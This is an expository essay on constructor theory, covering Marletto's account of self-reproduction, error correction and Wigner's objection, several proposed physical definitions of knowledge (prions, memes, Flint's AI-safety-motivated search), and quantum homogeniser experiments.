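Marletto considers a three-dimensional scanner that would reproduce a bacterium from generic resources by recording where everything is and copying it directly, without a recipe. The scanner would have no standard for telling damage from design, so it would copy both, which would limit its accuracy. A lineage of organisms that reproduced this way would accumulate errors until it failed. If the offspring is built from a separate recipe instead, a badly made part in the parent is not copied.

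The recipe does not have to specify everything, because a cell leaves elementary tasks to physics and chemistry. Marletto quotes the biologist George Williams, who compared organisms to a builder who lets gravity hold things in place and the wind carry off paint fumes.

Marletto argues that replicators also depend on vehicles. A replicator needs a copier to achieve high accuracy, and the copier wears out, so something has to keep rebuilding it from the recipe. In 2013, Dawkins doubted that life had to come packaged in organisms, because only self-replicating coded information is fundamental to Darwinian evolution. If Marletto is right, accurately copied genes could not last without vehicles of some kind.

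### Copying 4.6 million units

Copying a long sequence accurately depends heavily on error correction. If each unit has the same independent chance *p* of a copying error, the chance of copying *L* units without error is (1 − p)ᴸ. For the chromosome of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, *L* is about 4.6 million base pairs.

With an error rate of one in ten thousand, chosen for illustration, a copy would contain 460 errors on average, and the chance of a perfect copy would be about 1 in 10²⁰⁰. With an error rate of one in ten billion, about 99.95 per cent of copies would be perfect. After a thousand generations, about 63 per cent of lineages would still have the original sequence.

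Real bacteria are close to the lower rate. *Mutation Rate Inferred From Synonymous Substitutions in a Long-Term Evolution Experiment* estimated 8.9 × 10⁻¹¹ errors per base pair per generation, using 19 *E. coli* genomes from a 40,000-generation experiment. The estimate is based on mutations that leave the resulting protein the same, since selection has little effect on these.

Bacteria usually reach this accuracy in three stages. First, the copying enzyme selects a matching nucleotide. Then a proofreading enzyme removes most of the mismatches. According to *Fidelity of DNA replication*, proofreading alone improves accuracy by a factor of 10 to 1,000. Finally, mismatch repair corrects errors that remain. *Real-time monitoring of replication errors' fate reveals the origin and dynamics* (2024) reports that in *E. coli* it corrects more than 99 per cent of them and lowers the mutation rate by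 a factor of about 150. Based on the figures above, about 6 per cent of copies would contain an error without mismatch repair.

Mismatch repair illustrates what Marletto means by blind correction. One protein detects pairs of bases that do not match. Another cuts the newer strand, which for a few minutes after copying lacks the chemical marks found on the older one. The cell then corrects the new strand to match the old, without testing whether the gene works. Repair also depends on the bases being digital, because a mismatch is detectable only if most pairings are not allowed.

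Copying can be accurate without this method. *The Rate and Spectrum of Spontaneous Mutations in Mycobacterium smegmatis* describes a bacterium that lacks this kind of mismatch repair, and concludes that another mechanism must compensate. A lineage can also survive imperfect copying, since many mutations are harmless. But at hundreds of new errors per generation, selection could not remove the harmful ones fast enough to preserve a recipe of this length.

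### Measuring the appearance of design

Marletto thinks improbability is a poor measure of apparent design, though biologists sometimes describe organisms as improbable. The probabilities of independent things multiply, so if a certain eye and a certain kidney each had a one-in-a-million chance of arising, the chance of both arising would be one in a trillion, even if they belonged to different animals. But the pair would look much more designed than either organ alone only if the two worked together in the same animal.

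Marletto therefore counts the parts of a recipe that have to be just right. She calls a sub-recipe *fine-tuned* for the overall task if almost any slight change in its subtask would make the overall result much less accurate. A programmable constructor has the appearance of design if it can execute a recipe with several different fine-tuned sub-recipes, and she measures the degree of that appearance by their number. In a watch factory, the sub-recipe for cutting a gear with 60 teeth would be fine-tuned, since a gear with 61 would make the watch keep bad time, but the one for painting the dial would not, since a slightly different shade wouldn't affect the timekeeping.

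The measure matches the intuition about organs, but it doesn't yet give a definite number, because the count depends on how one divides up the recipe. Making all the gears could be one sub-recipe or ten. Marletto also gives no figures for a "slight" change or a "much lower" accuracy, so her definition can't be used to decide whether a bacterium has more of the appearance of design than a watch. Assembly theory, another approach to life, measures an object's complexity by how hard it is to assemble from scratch. Marletto and colleagues say that constructor theory instead aims to find the constraints that physics places on life.

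### How selection could begin

So far the argument shows only that an accurate self-reproducer could exist. A chemical laboratory with enough knowledge could build one, which would then keep reproducing on its own. Marletto also has to show that one could arise without a laboratory.

She describes natural selection as a construction that takes many generations. The substrates are populations of replicators. The constructor is the environment, which causes mutations and has limited resources, so some variants leave more copies than others. The environment can keep doing this, but it is a very poor constructor and produces a lot of waste along with knowledge. No-design laws allow natural selection because mutations are not directed at any particular result.

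Selection can also start with inaccurate replicators, provided each kind leaves at least one viable offspring on average, so that the kinds last long enough for the environment to select among them. In a harsh environment this takes an elaborate vehicle. In a stable one with plenty of raw material, Marletto argues, short strands of RNA could replicate without a vehicle. They would copy themselves badly but be simple enough to form by chance. Short recipes can tolerate high error rates. With an average of one error per hundred units copied, a strand of 50 units would still have about a 60 per cent chance of being copied perfectly.

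It is not obvious how such strands could evolve into a bacterium. A replicator needs a long recipe to specify error-correcting enzymes, but it cannot preserve a long recipe without those enzymes. This problem is known as Eigen's paradox, after the chemist Manfred Eigen. Marletto does not explain how replicators could have overcome it. She relies on existing theories of the origin of life for the claim that crude replicators can form spontaneously.

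Marletto asks whether life is possible under laws of physics that contain no design for it. She treats how likely life is to arise on a planet like Earth as a separate question, which would require predictions from actual conditions. A task can be possible even if it is never performed, so her conclusion is compatible with a universe full of life and with one in which life arose only once. She rejects Wigner's claim that the laws of physics would need to contain a design, but does not estimate the probability he was trying to calculate.

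### The reply to Wigner

Scientists had answered Wigner long before constructor theory. Fong (1966), in *Does Quantum Mechanics Exclude Life?*, pointed out that a strand of DNA does not produce itself directly. It acts as a template for its complement, which then acts as a template for the original, much as a photographer makes prints from a negative. If p(A;B) is the probability that *A* produces *B*, the probability that *A* reproduces through some intermediate is

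p(A;B;A) = Σ p(A;B) × p(B;A)

where the sum covers every possible intermediate *B*. Nearly all the terms may be tiny, but a single *B* that pairs well with *A* is enough to bring the total close to one. Wigner's random transformation left out special interactions of this kind. Fong also cites an example from nuclear physics, where neutrons multiply in a chain reaction without any biotonic law.

Marletto's reply to Wigner is more general than Fong's, which depends on the known chemistry of DNA. She notes that Wigner's calculation would apply to any constructor that makes a specialised product, so it would rule out car factories as well as bacteria. She thinks he mistook an untypical transformation for one that contains a design. A transformation can be very rare among all the mathematical possibilities and still consist of simple steps that are not specific to organisms, carried out under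 the control of a recipe. Wigner calculated that an organism would almost certainly not reproduce under a randomly chosen law, so he thought the law had to contain the knowledge. Marletto puts the knowledge in the recipe, which is part of the initial state. The recipe's origin still has to be explained, and she attributes it to natural selection.

Marletto is less satisfied with a reply by the mathematical physicist John Baez. Wigner had fixed in advance which parts of the system would count as parent, offspring and waste. Baez proved in 1989 that almost every transformation copies some single state, given a particular initial state and a suitable way of dividing up the system. She answers that a defender of Wigner could call that initial state infinitely unlikely. Copying one exact quantum state would also leave no room for evolution.

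To show that quantum theory permits self-reproduction, Marletto constructs a simplified model from *qubits*, the quantum counterparts of bits. A vehicle of one kind may hold a recipe for another kind, and the model requires the following:

recipe′ + vehicle + generic resources → recipe′ + vehicle + recipe′ + vehicle′ + waste

If the recipe is for the same kind of vehicle, this is ordinary self-reproduction. If it has mutated, the offspring has the new form.

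The copy phase uses a standard quantum operation, the controlled-NOT gate, which flips a second qubit if the first is 1 and leaves it alone if the first is 0. If the second qubit starts as 0, it ends up matching the first. Applying one gate per qubit copies the whole recipe. In the construction phase, the recipe controls which operations the vehicle performs on the generic resources. The waste is necessary because quantum transformations are reversible, so they cannot map many distinct initial states to fewer final ones. Marletto shows that there are more than enough final states, so many transformations would meet the requirement.

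The model rebuts the claim that quantum theory forbids self-reproduction, but it is weaker evidence that no design is hidden in the transformation. Marletto says that the construction phase breaks down into elementary operations that are not specific to any organism, but she does not list them. But any transformation of a finite set of qubits breaks down into elementary gates, even one that turns raw material straight into a bacterium. To rule out hidden design, one would have to show that the same small set of operations can build many different vehicles when only the recipe changes. Ribosomes come close to this in real cells, since the same ribosome can make a vast range of proteins.

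Pati and Braunstein had used a different argument to reach the opposite conclusion, that a quantum-mechanical organism could not replicate itself. They inferred this from their proof that no machine with finite resources can reliably reproduce arbitrary quantum states together with the programs for making them. Different states would require perfectly distinguishable programs, and since there are infinitely many states, the program would have to be infinitely large.

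Marletto accepts that such copying is impossible but denies that organisms do it. A bacterium only has to reproduce the attribute of being a bacterium, which a vast number of quantum states share, and it does not have to be able to make everything. Her analysis is closer to Pati and Braunstein's than the two conclusions suggest. They allow self-reproduction with finite resources when the states are perfectly distinguishable, and say DNA replication can be understood classically. In Marletto's model, the recipes for different organisms also have to be perfectly distinguishable.

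### Is the recipe really necessary?

Marletto claims that a recipe is both necessary and sufficient for accurate self-reproduction. If so, accurate self-reproduction anywhere, not only on Earth, requires DNA or something that does the same job. In an interview with Freiberger (2020), *Life, choice, other problems...and some answers*, she predicts that life anywhere in the universe will use the replicator-vehicle logic, whatever its chemistry.

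She describes the result as proved, but the argument is less formal than that suggests. She argues by elimination that a new copy of the recipe must come from blind copying, rejecting a further recipe and the laws of physics as sources. She does not show that these three are the only possible sources. A system might, for example, keep its organisation in the proportions of its ingredients, with no separate recipe. Terms such as "a few tasks", "physically simple" and "non-specific" also have no exact measure, which makes it hard to test a proposed counterexample by calculation.

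The argument for sufficiency also has a gap. Generic resources perform elementary tasks only to a limited accuracy, yet Marletto concludes that self-reproduction can be as accurate as one likes. Error correction would have to supply the extra accuracy. Computer scientists have theorems that specify when unreliable parts can form a reliable computer, but she offers no equivalent for machines that build things. Her conclusion is plausible given how accurately bacteria reproduce, but their example doesn't show that accuracy has no limit.

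Research on the origin of life could test the claim that a recipe is necessary. *Predicting species emergence in simulated complex pre-biotic networks* distinguishes two main schools. The *replicator-first* school holds that life began with a self-copying molecule such as RNA. The *metabolism-first* school holds that life began with a network of reactions among simpler molecules, and that the network came to reproduce as a whole.

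GARD is the most developed metabolism-first model of inheritance without templates. It describes clusters of lipids, the fatty molecules that form cell membranes. The molecules in a cluster help others join, so the cluster's composition affects which molecules it takes up. A large cluster splits, and some compositions tend to reappear in the resulting clusters. *Systems protobiology* (2018), which presents the case for GARD, calls these compositions *composomes*. They carry information in the proportions of different molecules rather than in the sequence of any one molecule.

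If composomes could evolve to reproduce as accurately as a bacterium, Marletto's claim would be false. *Self-Reproduction and Darwinian Evolution in Autocatalytic Chemical Reaction Systems* (2021) reports that Vasas and colleagues found that networks based on GARD could not evolve, because their compositions were not heritable. The same group later worked with the biologist Stuart Kauffman and identified conditions under which a different kind of network could evolve. GARD's proponents answer in *Twenty Years of "Lipid World"* that a version in which molecules help one another, instead of themselves, responds better to selection. But they say it is an open question whether reproduction by composition alone could support anything like adaptation, in which later changes build on earlier accidents.

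Marletto's argument leaves room for such systems at the start of life. She allows inaccurate self-reproducers to do without a vehicle, and she says in an endnote that metabolism-first proposals without templates would have to rely on elementary operations. Her claim applies only once accuracy is high and can keep improving. A cluster of lipids has no obvious way to reach that stage, because it has no list of units to check one by one. *Evolution from Composome to RNA Replicase* (2026) treats the two schools as complementary and extends GARD to clusters of short nucleotide chains, where template copying could operate alongside networks of mutual catalysis.

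## Does the definition separate knowledge from other things that last?

Marletto's argument explains why an accurate self-reproducer needs a recipe that keeps itself in existence. Many other things last or get copied, and a good definition of knowledge should either exclude them or give a reason to include them. It should also cover what people ordinarily call knowledge, even when that knowledge is soon lost. The most useful of the five conditions here is that most variants of the information would last less well in the same environment.

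### Rocks, crystals and prions

A rock can last for billions of years. The scratches on it may count as information, since they could have been different and someone could copy them elsewhere. But they are not knowledge, because they do not contribute to their own survival. The rock would have kept almost any other scratches just as well. The laws that King Hammurabi of Babylon had carved in stone nearly 3,800 years ago do count as knowledge, because scribes kept copying them for more than a thousand years and would not have done so for most other strings of signs.

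A growing crystal is harder to dismiss because molecules from the surrounding liquid settle into places that continue its existing pattern. Marletto counts crystals as crude replicators, which are so inaccurate that their existence needs no special explanation, and she attributes the regular shapes of crystals to symmetries in the laws of physics. If a substance can crystallise in only one way, its arrangement could not have been different and so holds no information.

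Some substances, however, have several crystal forms, and a seed of one form makes the liquid around it crystallise in that form. In 1998 a new, less soluble form of the HIV drug ritonavir appeared during production. It spread so readily that the manufacturer could no longer reliably make the old one. The crystal could have taken a different form, it caused its own spread, and it displaced the known alternative. It therefore seems to qualify as knowledge, though a choice between two forms amounts to only one bit. A defender of the definition can treat knowledge as a matter of degree, as Molnar does, but then has to accept that the lowest degrees include things nobody would call knowledge.

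Prions, which are further up the scale, are misfolded proteins that make normal copies of the same protein take on their shape. They cause fatal brain diseases such as scrapie in sheep. Molnar lists prions among the replicators. The information is in the shape, because the amino acid sequence stays the same.

*The Evolution of Culture* (Deutsch 2023, written in 1994) tests whether something is a replicator by asking whether a change to it would be inherited. Dyeing a peacock's tail red does not give its offspring red tails, but later generations do inherit a change to a gene for the tail's pattern, so the replicator is the gene rather than the tail. Prions pass this test, since they come in several strains and each strain spreads its own shape. Most other ways of folding the protein would not spread. By the definition, a prion embodies a little knowledge of how to convert a normal protein.

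### Parasites and chain letters

Some stretches of DNA spread without helping the organism. The human genome contains about half a million copies of a sequence called LINE-1. A complete LINE-1 codes for proteins that copy it and insert the copy elsewhere in the genome. Only about a hundred copies can still do this. These meet the definition of knowledge, but the broken copies, like junk DNA, do not.

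Deutsch would not exclude a sequence from knowledge for being useless or harmful to the organism, because natural selection adapts genes only to their own replication. He imagines a species of bird that would be most numerous if every bird nested in April. A gene variant that made birds nest in March would spread because those birds would get the best sites, even though the total number of birds would fall.

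Computer viruses qualify for the same reason as working LINE-1 copies. Molnar notes that a single missing semicolon can stop a self-copying program from working. A successful virus embodies knowledge of an operating system's weaknesses, even if it harms the computer's owner.

A typical chain letter promises good luck to people who send on copies and misfortune to those who do not. Few other letters would persuade their readers to copy them, so this one meets all five conditions even though its promise is false. Molnar's account of long-lived false ideas also applies here, since the letter encodes something about its readers' hopes and fears but nothing about luck. This account is consistent, but it makes constructor-theoretic knowledge closer to know-how than to knowledge of facts.

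### Rational and anti-rational memes

False beliefs that spread are a more serious problem, because people usually value knowledge for its truth. Deutsch approaches them through the theory of memes. A gene's copying is complete once it is in the offspring, but a meme that reaches a new mind still has to compete with rival ideas there, including variants that its new holder deliberately invents. Deutsch describes two ways memes survive this competition.

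*Rational memes* survive because people criticise them and still find them useful, whereas *anti-rational memes* survive by disabling their holders' ability to criticise them. Deutsch's main examples of anti-rational memes come from religion. Religious communities may bring up children to feel guilt or fear for departing from rituals, and some parents keep up the rituals after they stop believing the doctrines.

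Anti-rational memes do best in what Deutsch calls a static society, where ways of life do not noticeably change within a lifetime. Rational memes tend to disrupt such a society, since people who understand an idea find new uses for it. If people know that a fruit is poisonous, some may use it to kill enemies, and others may discover that small doses are pleasant or work as medicine. Each new use changes the society a little. Deutsch argues that belief in the power of the Holy Spirit carries no such risk, because nobody will ever find a way to put that power to new uses.

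Deutsch argues that deep truths have the best chance of surviving in a changing society, where an idea's critics have many different and unpredictable purposes. People often prefer false ideas, but which ones they prefer varies from person to person and over time. A deep truth can stay useful to people who want very different things. Persistence is therefore connected with truth, but only where people are free to criticise.

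In an example from Deutsch, children who fear a certain hobgoblin grow up to make their own children fear it. To last for many generations, the hobgoblin story has to exploit real and widespread weaknesses of the human mind, so Deutsch holds that it embodies true knowledge of those weaknesses. The hobgoblin doesn't have to exist, and the story may even spread better if it doesn't, because storytellers can then give the hobgoblin any attributes they like.

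This explains how a false belief can embody knowledge, but it weakens the link between knowledge and truth. If whatever makes an idea spread counts as knowledge of the idea's surroundings, then every lasting idea embodies some truth by definition, though that truth may have nothing to do with the idea's subject. Whether the idea itself is true depends on how well people have criticised it.

Even free criticism doesn't eliminate every falsehood. Deutsch says an idea can be useful by being beautiful or easy to remember, among other ways, and false ideas can be both. The belief that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon was in print before anyone had flown in space, and it remains common. Most people have no reason to check it, and it doesn't disable anyone's critical faculties, so it fits neither of Deutsch's types very well.

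It can also be hard to identify what has lasted. Newton wrote his mechanics in Latin, and physicists have since changed its language, notation and concepts, and the way they teach it. Deutsch concludes that only the abstract knowledge has survived unchanged. But in constructor theory, copying information means giving a second substrate the same attribute as the first. Newton's Latin text and a modern textbook have the same attribute only if one groups together all possible expressions of his mechanics, and someone has to understand the mechanics to decide which expressions belong. DNA does not raise this difficulty, because cells copy its letters without interpreting them.

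### Knowledge that does not last

Suppose a mathematician writes down a correct proof, shows it to nobody and dies in a fire that also burns the paper. The proof did not keep itself in existence, so a literal reading of the definition excludes it. A defender can reply that Deutsch's definition requires only that knowledge "tends to" preserve itself, and Marletto's only that it "can". The proof could have had that tendency or ability without ever showing it, just as a glass can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Other mathematicians would have kept the proof if they had read it, and would have rejected most variants, since a random change to a proof usually introduces a mistake.

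This reply does not work for a fact that nobody wants. Suppose someone counts the peas in a packet, writes "1,204" on a scrap of paper and throws it away. Anyone who found the scrap would treat it the same way whatever the number was. Deutsch accepts a similar result for memes, saying that "not just any truth will do" and that a lasting idea has to be a useful truth. In ordinary English, though, the person who counted the peas knows how many there are. Constructor theory uses the word "knowledge" more narrowly than everyday speech here, but more broadly for prions and chain letters.

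A useful skill can last even if it kills people who practise it. For centuries, craftsmen gilded metal by coating it with a mixture of gold and mercury and heating it until the mercury evaporated. The fumes poisoned many of them, but the craft lasted because they could train apprentices first. Harm to the holder matters only if it comes before the skill has spread. If a chemist died while first trying a new process and left no notes, the process would be lost like the burnt proof, even though others might have kept it if they had learned it.

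The definition also doesn't specify the period over which something must preserve itself. Deutsch points out that a gene variant can displace all its rivals and then drive the species to extinction. Such a variant may preserve itself very well over a hundred generations but destroy itself within a thousand, so whether it counts as knowledge depends on the period one chooses.

### Does "suitable environment" make the definition trivial?

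The defence of the burnt proof relied on an environment in which the proof would have lasted. The same method could apparently make any information count as knowledge. One can imagine a machine that copies a particular random string of letters wherever it finds it and shreds every other text. Near that machine, the string would preserve itself, unlike its variants. A similar machine is conceivable for any string.

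The objection depends on choosing the environment to suit the information. Let K(x, E) mean that information *x* causes itself to remain in existence in environment *E*, while most variants of *x* do not. The trivial claim is then:

For every x, there is some E such that K(x, E).

If we choose the environment first, very few pieces of information meet the condition. The simplest restriction is therefore to call something knowledge only relative to a stated environment. Relative to the community of mathematicians, which already exists and would judge any other proof by the same standards, the burnt proof is knowledge and the random string is not.

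Another restriction could exclude environments that already contain the information. The shredding machine must have some record of the string to recognise it, so the machine's design explains why the string survives. Marletto and colleagues rule out laws of physics specifically designed to preserve the information, but their condition does not mention machines or people.

Extending the condition to the whole environment would exclude too much. The insulin gene, for example, would be useless without the genes for the cell receptors that insulin binds to. One could treat the insulin and receptor genes as a single body of knowledge and ask whether they preserve themselves together. They do, because they help keep the animal alive until it breeds. The string and its machine fail the same test, because nothing about them causes anyone to repair the machine when it wears out.

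Another approach is to measure knowledge by the range of environments in which information lasts. Molnar takes survival through many rounds of copying in a wide variety of environments as a sign of a great deal of knowledge. Marletto and colleagues conjecture that systems that withstand noisy surroundings better must contain more knowledge. On either view, a string that needs its own machine would contain almost none. But comparing ranges requires weighting different environments, and Marletto criticised Wigner's approach because any weighting of possible laws would be arbitrary. Stating which environment the information lasts in avoids the need for a weighting.

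### Flint's search for a physical definition

Alex Flint, an AI safety researcher, looked for a physical definition of knowledge so that he could tell whether, for example, a robot vacuum cleaner had learned more about its household than anyone intended, without having to trust its own reports. In his essay series *The accumulation of knowledge*, Flint (2021) asks what it means for knowledge to build up in one region of a closed physical system. He considers four accounts and finds a counterexample to each.

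A map in a computer's memory contains knowledge of a coastline, even though its pattern of zeros and ones looks nothing like the coast. This contradicts the simplest account of knowledge, in which a region gains knowledge as it comes to resemble its surroundings, as a paper map resembles a coastline.

Flint then tries *mutual information*, which measures how much one thing reveals about another:

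I(M; T) = H(T) − H(T | M)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the territory, and H(T | M) is the uncertainty that remains once someone knows the state of the map. A definition based on this reduction in uncertainty includes the map in the computer, but also almost everything else. A rock orbiting the Earth absorbs light reflected by the planet, which leaves minute traces in the rock. In principle, someone could use these traces to work out a great deal about human affairs, but it would be odd to say that the rock was accumulating knowledge.

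To exclude the rock, Flint considers only systems with a *digital abstraction layer*, a set of large-scale states, such as the zeros and ones in a computer, whose changes one can predict without knowing the underlying physical details. He then measures the mutual information between those states and the surroundings. By this measure, a video camera that recorded constantly would gain far more knowledge than a person, although the person can do much more with what they have seen.

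*Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* looks instead for knowledge in what a system does. Suppose a computer-driven go-kart uses a camera to estimate the shape of a right-hand bend. If someone could freeze the world and substitute a left-hand bend, the kart would handle the new bend worse than if it had approached it normally, because it is already set to turn right. Flint takes this drop in performance as a sign of knowledge. A simpler kart, which drives straight until it hits a wall and then corrects its course, would do equally well either way. Adding a data recorder to the simpler kart would not change that, so the test excludes recordings that a system never uses.

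Flint's counterexample to this account is a ship whose crew draw an accurate map of a coastline. The ship sinks before anyone has used or shared the map. The map never affected anyone's actions, but Flint thinks it would be strange to deny that it was knowledge. He is not satisfied with any of the four accounts.

Constructor theory's definition classifies most of these examples sensibly. It does not require a map to look like a coast. It excludes the traces in the rock and the camera's recordings, because different traces or recordings would have lasted just as well. The sunken map is like the burnt proof, because sailors would have kept this accurate map if they had received it, but would have discarded most inaccurate ones after finding that rocks were not where the maps showed them.

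The go-kart is a more difficult case. Its estimate of the bend guides its steering, so the estimate counts as knowledge by Flint's test, but the computer replaces it within seconds, and the estimate does nothing to keep itself in existence. A defender of the definition could say that the knowledge is in the program, which engineers keep because it steers well. But then the kart has knowledge of how to estimate bends and none of the bend in front of it. People and animals also rely on short-lived information, such as the position of an approaching car. Leaving this information out seems more damaging than leaving out the count of the peas, because it is useful.

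Flint ends the series with a literature review that covers probability theory, the philosophical debate about justified true belief, and essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI. The review does not mention Deutsch or constructor theory, although Deutsch also aims to define knowledge in physical terms without first assuming a knower. Flint writes that he has probably missed a lot of relevant work.

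### Justification, luck and history

The traditional definition, justified true belief, gives different answers in many of these cases. It includes the count of the peas and what the mathematician knew before the fire. It excludes prions, viruses and genes, which are not beliefs, and belief in the hobgoblin, which is false. These answers are closer to ordinary usage. But philosophers still do not agree on how to exclude Gettier's cases, in which a belief is true only by luck. Molnar lists several attempts, including requiring that the belief not depend on a false step, or that a reliable process produced it.

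Constructor theory also has difficulty with information that survives by luck. In the tenth century a scribe copied several works by Archimedes onto parchment, including the only surviving copy of his *Method*. In the thirteenth century another scribe scraped off the ink and used the parchment for a prayer book. Nobody read the *Method* again until 1906, when a scholar deciphered the traces under the prayers. For nearly seven centuries it survived because people wanted the prayer book, and almost any other text would have survived there just as well.

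If knowledge must actually cause its own survival, the *Method* stopped being knowledge in the thirteenth century and became knowledge again in 1906. If it only has to be able to do so, the *Method* was knowledge throughout. Marletto's use of "can" supports the second reading, which also counts the burnt proof as knowledge.

In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), the philosopher Ruth Garrett Millikan instead looks to the past. She argues that a thing's *proper function* is whatever its ancestors did that helps to explain why it exists. A heart's function is to pump blood because earlier hearts pumped blood, which helped to produce later hearts. A diseased heart still has this function even if it can't perform it.

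Millikan explains the content of signals in a similar way. When a honeybee dances, other bees fly in the direction the dance indicates. In the past this helped the colony only when there was nectar in that direction. The dance therefore represents nectar there, and it is false if there is none.

This explains what information is about and how it can be wrong, which constructor theory's definition does not. On this account, a map is about a coast, and not the other way around, because the map was drawn to fit the coast, even though their mutual information is the same in both directions. The account also allows the hobgoblin story to be false however well it spreads, because its words get their meanings from a long history of use.

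The two views differ on information that arises by chance. Suppose lightning happened to assemble a working gene inside a cell, identical to one in a living bacterium. On Millikan's view, the new gene would have no function because it would have no history. Constructor theory's definition doesn't depend on origins, so the gene would be knowledge as soon as it could preserve itself. But Deutsch also says that the hobgoblin story embodies knowledge *of* human weaknesses, and the definition does not explain what makes it knowledge of one thing rather than another. One could combine the two views by using self-preservation to decide whether information is knowledge and history to decide what it is about.

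### The Bayesian challenge

Molnar sees a challenge to Popper's view that evidence never makes a theory probable. It comes from cognitive science, where many researchers model learning with Bayes' theorem:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the probability a learner gives a hypothesis before seeing evidence *E*, and P(H | E) is the probability the learner should give it afterwards. On this account, learning means shifting confidence from some hypotheses to others.

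Such models could explain how children learn so much from so little. A two-year-old who has heard the word "horse" in a handful of sentences can use it very accurately in new situations. Molnar cites experiments in which children perform very much as an ideal Bayesian learner would, and evidence that the brain constantly compares its expectations with incoming signals.

This evidence concerns how people acquire knowledge. It conflicts with the Popperian account of learning that Deutsch combines with the definition, but not with the definition itself, which does not specify how knowledge has to arise. Self-preserving information could come from either Bayesian inference or guesswork.

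Some Bayesians reply that Popper's main insight follows from Bayes' theorem. A hypothesis that makes *E* certain is refuted if *E* does not occur, but the occurrence of *E* does not prove it, because other hypotheses may also predict *E*. Molnar objects that Bayesian inference cannot begin without some prior probabilities, which must come from somewhere else, such as genetic or cultural evolution. Deutsch denies that Bayesian inference has any part in creating knowledge. Molnar thinks this dismisses too much experimental evidence.

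Molnar proposes a compromise that draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In his account, genetic evolution gave animals brains that work roughly like networks for Bayesian inference. Such brains are good at detecting patterns, but they cannot by themselves account for science, because other animals have them too and only humans have a culture that builds on itself over generations. Molnar compares memes to software that runs on these brains. Each layer of software makes further layers possible. Speech sounds made words possible, for example, and words allowed people to form religious doctrines and scientific explanations. He describes the proposal as speculative because there is little evidence about how language and culture began.

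The compromise fits Deutsch's definition better than Molnar's own version, which requires knowledge to help cause its own copying. A child who sees a ball roll behind a sofa and works out where it will reappear has learned something, but will probably never pass it on. Much of what Bayesian brains learn would therefore not count as knowledge under Molnar's version. Deutsch's definition would still require the child's conclusion to help keep itself in existence, and the child may forget it as soon as the ball reappears.

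## Has the theory been tested, and can knowledge be measured?

Nobody has yet tested what constructor theory claims about life or knowledge. In their 2026 review, Marletto and colleagues describe experiments on information and thermodynamics, all of which used a few qubits. For life and knowledge, they only outline an experiment, which would require a way to measure knowledge.

Physicists can test the principles of constructor theory only indirectly, because the principles constrain other theories. They can test theories that obey the principles, or try to perform a task that the principles forbid.

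### Information and the gravity experiment

The best-known proposal would test whether gravity has quantum features, which physicists do not know. Marletto and Vedral suggest putting each of two tiny masses, weighing around a nanogram, into a quantum superposition of two positions and letting them interact only through gravity. The masses might then become *entangled*, meaning that separate descriptions of each mass would leave out part of the state of the pair. According to a theorem that Marletto and Vedral derived from constructor theory, gravity could not entangle the masses if it were purely classical, meaning that one could measure all its properties together to any accuracy.

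The theorem assumes the interoperability principle, by which any two information media together form a third. It also assumes *locality*, by which acting on one system changes nothing about another system elsewhere. If the masses became entangled, the result would indirectly support the interoperability principle. If they did not, the experiment alone would not show whether gravity is classical, current theories predict the effect wrongly, or one of the two principles is false.

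Nobody has performed this experiment. The physicist J. Jones and his team have simulated it using nuclear magnetic resonance, with atomic nuclei as qubits. They used noise to model the change from a quantum mediator to a classical one. The simulation checked the reasoning on systems that physicists already knew to be quantum, so it did not test gravity itself.

Interoperability matters for knowledge because it allows the same information to pass from DNA to a computer's memory, a transfer biologists already make routinely. The gravity experiment would extend the principle to an unusual case but would not add to the evidence about genes or books.

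### Relative deterioration

The work on thermodynamics is further along, and it produced the measure that the review would like to apply to organisms. *Relative deterioration* combines the two requirements for a constructor, accuracy and reliability, in a single number:

δ(n) = ε / S(n)

Here ε is the machine's error at the task, and S(n) is its *steadiness*, or how close its state after *n* uses is to its original state. Both come from *fidelity*, a measure of similarity between quantum states that is 1 for identical states and 0 for perfectly distinguishable ones. The error is 1 minus the fidelity between the actual and intended outputs.

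A machine with an error of 0.01 and a steadiness of 0.5 has a relative deterioration of 0.02. If further use lowers its steadiness to 0.001, its relative deterioration rises to 10. To find out whether a task is possible, one considers larger and larger machines, used more and more times. If relative deterioration falls towards zero, the machines approach a perfect constructor. If it grows without limit, they do not, though a different kind of machine still might.

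Marletto, Vedral and colleagues (2020), in *Emergence of Constructor-based Irreversibility in Quantum Systems*, applied the measure to a machine called the *quantum homogeniser*. It consists of *N* qubits that all start in the same state, and its task is to bring another qubit, the substrate, into that state. The substrate meets the machine's qubits one at a time, and at each meeting they undergo a *partial swap*:

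U = cos η × (no change) + i sin η × (full swap)

The number η sets the strength of the interaction between the machine and the substrate. When η is small, each interaction changes both only slightly.

The researchers compared the task of turning a *pure* state into a *mixed* state with the reverse task. A pure state is as definite as quantum theory allows, while a mixed state is like the result of a coin toss that nobody has looked at. The machine is much better at mixing than at purifying, even though every partial swap is reversible, which might suggest that the tasks are either both possible or both impossible.

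A three-qubit machine with η = π/4 shows why. Each meeting halves the substrate's remaining distance from its target. The pure state here is a qubit that is certain to read 0, and the mixed state is one that reads 0 with probability 0.55. In the mixing task, the substrate's probability of reading 0 goes from 1 to 0.775, 0.663 and finally 0.606. In the purifying task, it goes from 0.55 to 0.775, 0.888 and finally 0.944. Both tasks end 0.056 from their targets, but the error is about 0.003 for mixing and 0.056 for purifying.

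The errors differ because fidelity reflects how easily one could detect the discrepancy. If a coin should always land heads, a single tail reveals the fault, but it takes many tosses to tell a slightly biased coin from a fair one. For the same reason, a purifying machine wears out much faster than one that does the reverse. If a pure qubit in the machine takes on 1 per cent of a fully mixed substrate's state, its fidelity to its original state falls by 0.5 per cent, while a fully mixed qubit that takes on 1 per cent of a pure state loses only 0.0025 per cent.

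### The photon experiment

The team tested this with single photons. An optical switch sent each photon either along the substrate's path or along one of three paths that represented the machine's qubits. Three fibre beam splitters acted as the partial swaps. For the first use of the machine, the measurements agreed well with the theory, and the mixing machine always had the smaller error.

Testing repeated use was harder. After each use, the researchers worked out what state the machine would be in and prepared new photons as close to that state as they could. They reproduced the correlations they observed among the machine's qubits, but could not directly measure the entanglement. With weak interactions (η = 0.3 and η = 0.12), relative deterioration fell for the mixing task and rose for the purifying task as the machine grew and was used more times.

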